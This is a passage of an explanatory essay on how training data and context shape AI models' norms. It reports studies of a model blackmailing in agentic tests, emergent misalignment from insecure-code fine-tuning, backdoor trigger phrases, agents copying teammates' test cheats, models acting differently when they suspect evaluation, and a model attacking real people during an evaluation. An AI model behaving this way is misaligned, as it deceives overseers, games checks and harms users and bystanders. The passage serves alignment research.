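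The size principle may explain why tools matter even when nobody uses them. If every example of good conduct comes from a chat without tools, the narrowest rule that fits the examples is to behave well in chats without tools. Adding a few tool descriptions is enough to rule that out. However, the researchers also made the system prompts more complex, some of which were meant to describe a situation in which helping would be acceptable, so the prompts may account for most of the effect.

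Anthropic did not predict this failure and explained it only afterwards. An assessment during Claude 4's training found the blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues write that the cause wasn't clear at first. Someone who knew what the safety data contained could reasonably have predicted that the model would behave worse with tools than in chat, but could hardly have predicted blackmail in particular.

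### One model in six languages

Gaps between languages are easier to predict, because most models train mainly on English. Farid and colleagues asked 13 openly released models moral questions in six languages. On a test called UniMoral, the correct answer in each language is the majority view of people who answered in that language. The models' average score, from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

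This order roughly follows how much of the web is in each language, so this kind of failure was predictable. It is less clear that the models failed by applying English speakers' norms to everyone. The Hindi score is so low that it may have little to do with norms. On a yes-or-no test with evenly divided answers, a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.33 by this measure. A model that applied American norms to Indian questions should score higher, because the two countries share many norms. As with the historical models, we would need to separate the questions on which the two countries agree from those on which they differ.

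The results on a Chinese test also fit poorly with the idea that models learn the norms of a language's speakers from text in that language. Chinese annotators supplied the correct answers, but the models scored highest when the questions were in Russian. That score was only 0.51, and the scores in English, Chinese and Spanish were close behind, so asking in Chinese probably gave no advantage.

Farid and colleagues then used another model to sort the explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, one of the better models, by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common theory in five languages, accounting for 38% to 56% of explanations. In Hindi, the most common was deontology, which judges acts by duties, at 38%. The emphasis on duties in Hindi is broadly in line with research on South Asian values. But the equally strong emphasis on consequences in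 Arabic, Chinese and Russian suggests that the model mostly reasons in the same way across languages.

The researchers also checked whether wording about particular values made the models more likely to permit an act. In English, Russian and Chinese, words about care and fairness made permission more likely, while words about loyalty, authority and sanctity made it less likely. In Hindi, words about loyalty made permission much more likely. These patterns were unstable, with words about care predicting permission in four of the six languages when the questions were translations, but in none of them on UniMoral. The word lists were also translated from English, so they may not reflect how people talk about loyalty in Hindi.

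None of these tests changed the training data. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model on more Hindi text about everyday life and another on the same amount of Hindi text about an unrelated subject, such as engineering. If both improved equally on the moral questions, the original problem would have been the model's weak Hindi.

### When post-training favours one side

A finished model may also get a community's norms wrong because later training has made them harder for the model to use. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this with questions about everyday decisions on which cultures differ. One such question might be whether a woman should accept a job abroad or stay near her parents. An individualist and a collectivist would give different but reasonable answers.

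For each of the six dimensions, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other, which made 12 copies for each of the three models. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training. The copies soon chose their trained side on nearly every new question, including those on the excluded topics.

That was the intended effect, but the copies also lost the ability to take the other side on request. A copy trained to be individualist eventually gave the individualist answer even when the prompt described the collectivist view and told the model to follow it. This happened later when the model answered in its own words than when it chose between two options.

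The same damage occurred with preference training and reinforcement learning. These methods reward preferred answers but penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. If answers on one side earn a reward higher by Δ, training in the ideal case multiplies the odds of that side by e^(βΔ), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the two sides start out equally likely and Δ is 0.1, a β of 10 gives the favoured side 73% of the answers, and a β of 50 gives it 99.3%. A slight majority among raters can therefore make the minority's view practically disappear from the model's answers.

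Refusal explained only a small share of the copies' failures to follow instructions. To test for refusal, Dierking and colleagues showed the copies both answers and asked which one expressed the collectivist view. On most questions where a copy failed to follow an instruction, it also failed to pick out the right answer.

The Llama copies hadn't permanently lost this knowledge, though. The researchers briefly trained them to recognise which answer expressed which view, without telling them to adopt either. Their ability to recognise the views and their ability to follow either one on request both rose from near zero to over 90%, and they largely kept their trained preference. The similar wording of the two tasks may explain some of this recovery, but such brief training seems unlikely to have taught a model collectivism from nothing.

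This makes gaps in pretraining data harder to find. A model that misjudges what people in another country approve of may still have been pretrained on plenty of text by them. Farid and colleagues can't tell whether the Hindi and Arabic scores reflect too little text or one-sided post-training. Comparing each finished model with its base model would help distinguish the two.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy, in which the developer states how often each view should appear and training penalises departures from that mix. If ordinary training would produce a 99 to 1 split and the developer wants an even one, giving those two splits equal weight produces about 91 to 9. They tried a practical version on one small model, with encouraging results, but didn't test whether the model could still follow the other view on request. Deployed models aren't trained on a single value at a time,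 so the losses in ordinary use may well be smaller.

### How a narrow bad habit spreads

Further training can also damage norms it doesn't cover. In the best-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, for example by recommending that AI systems enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Tice and colleagues' good examples did not reliably prevent this effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

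In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase appeared. Someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have concluded that its norms were intact.

The leading explanation is the persona account, in which secretly sabotaging a user's code is evidence that the assistant is a bad character. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in the internal activity of misaligned models. Strengthening one feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. In pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

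If that is right, the fine-tuning brought out something the model had learned from ordinary text about bad people. It doesn't follow that developers should remove villains from the training data. Tice and colleagues' filtered model also became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, but their filter removed text about AI systems and left human villains in place. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model trained without human villains would resist misalignment better or just be worse at recognising villainy.

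The persona account may not be the whole explanation. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned, but only when training also penalised it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. General misalignment was apparently easier to learn than bad medical advice alone. This could be because the model already had a bad character to draw on, as the persona account holds, or because general misalignment required changing fewer of its parameters.

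Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 that the effect can arise without anyone choosing bad examples. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also became willing to sabotage research and cooperate with malicious users. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat but did not develop the other behaviors. The permission seems to have kept the model from associating cheating with bad character.

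The same study supports the diagnosis of Claude 4 better than the blackmail experiments do. After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, the misaligned model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training was effective. The researchers knew where the misconduct had come from, and could see that safety data without agentic tasks had failed to remove it.

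### Cheating in company

A model's behavior can also change without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. The agents had instructions not to do this, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

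Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All these agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In a live team, a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its teammates to cheat too, which would exaggerate the difference. Vaid therefore also planted records and changed one thing at a time. The rows below come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

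| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record | 6% |
| Only a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A record with one accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Whether the reviewer accepted the cheat clearly matters. An accepted cheat undermines both of the expectations in Bicchieri's account, about what others do and about what they approve of. But agents can also learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass, which would explain why a third of them cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had rejected.

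Honest teammates reduced cheating if they spoke up early. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 of 80 after two warnings. In another experiment, 82% cheated despite a warning when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted.

Vaid tested finished models without changing their training, so the experiments can't show which text made them so easy to influence. They do show that following a rule alone is poor evidence of a robust norm. Training on human text doesn't make this weakness inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result can't be attributed to Anthropic's training data, because the two companies' models differ in almost everything. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates'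 cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The habit mostly stayed within the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. But developers train models on records of agents at work, and an accepted cheat in such a record would become training data. Vaid leaves open whether this would do lasting damage. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that it could, at least if training rewarded the cheat.

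### Models that suspect a test

All these findings rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, which is getting harder to defend. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

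A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a narrower measure, which counts transcripts where the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, and found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

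Models may behave better when they suspect a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to the start of a honeypot task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

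Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction when they compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and wrong descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

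The effect of test awareness therefore varies, so researchers can't simply subtract a fixed amount for it. It matters less when they compare two copies of a model, provided that both are equally likely to identify a scenario as a test. Training one copy on documents about AI safety could easily make it more likely to do so, because such documents often describe tests. Claude Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that model can't have recognised it from its pretraining data. Later models may well have been trained on text about it.

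Bad conduct can do harm even when a model suspects it is being tested. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.
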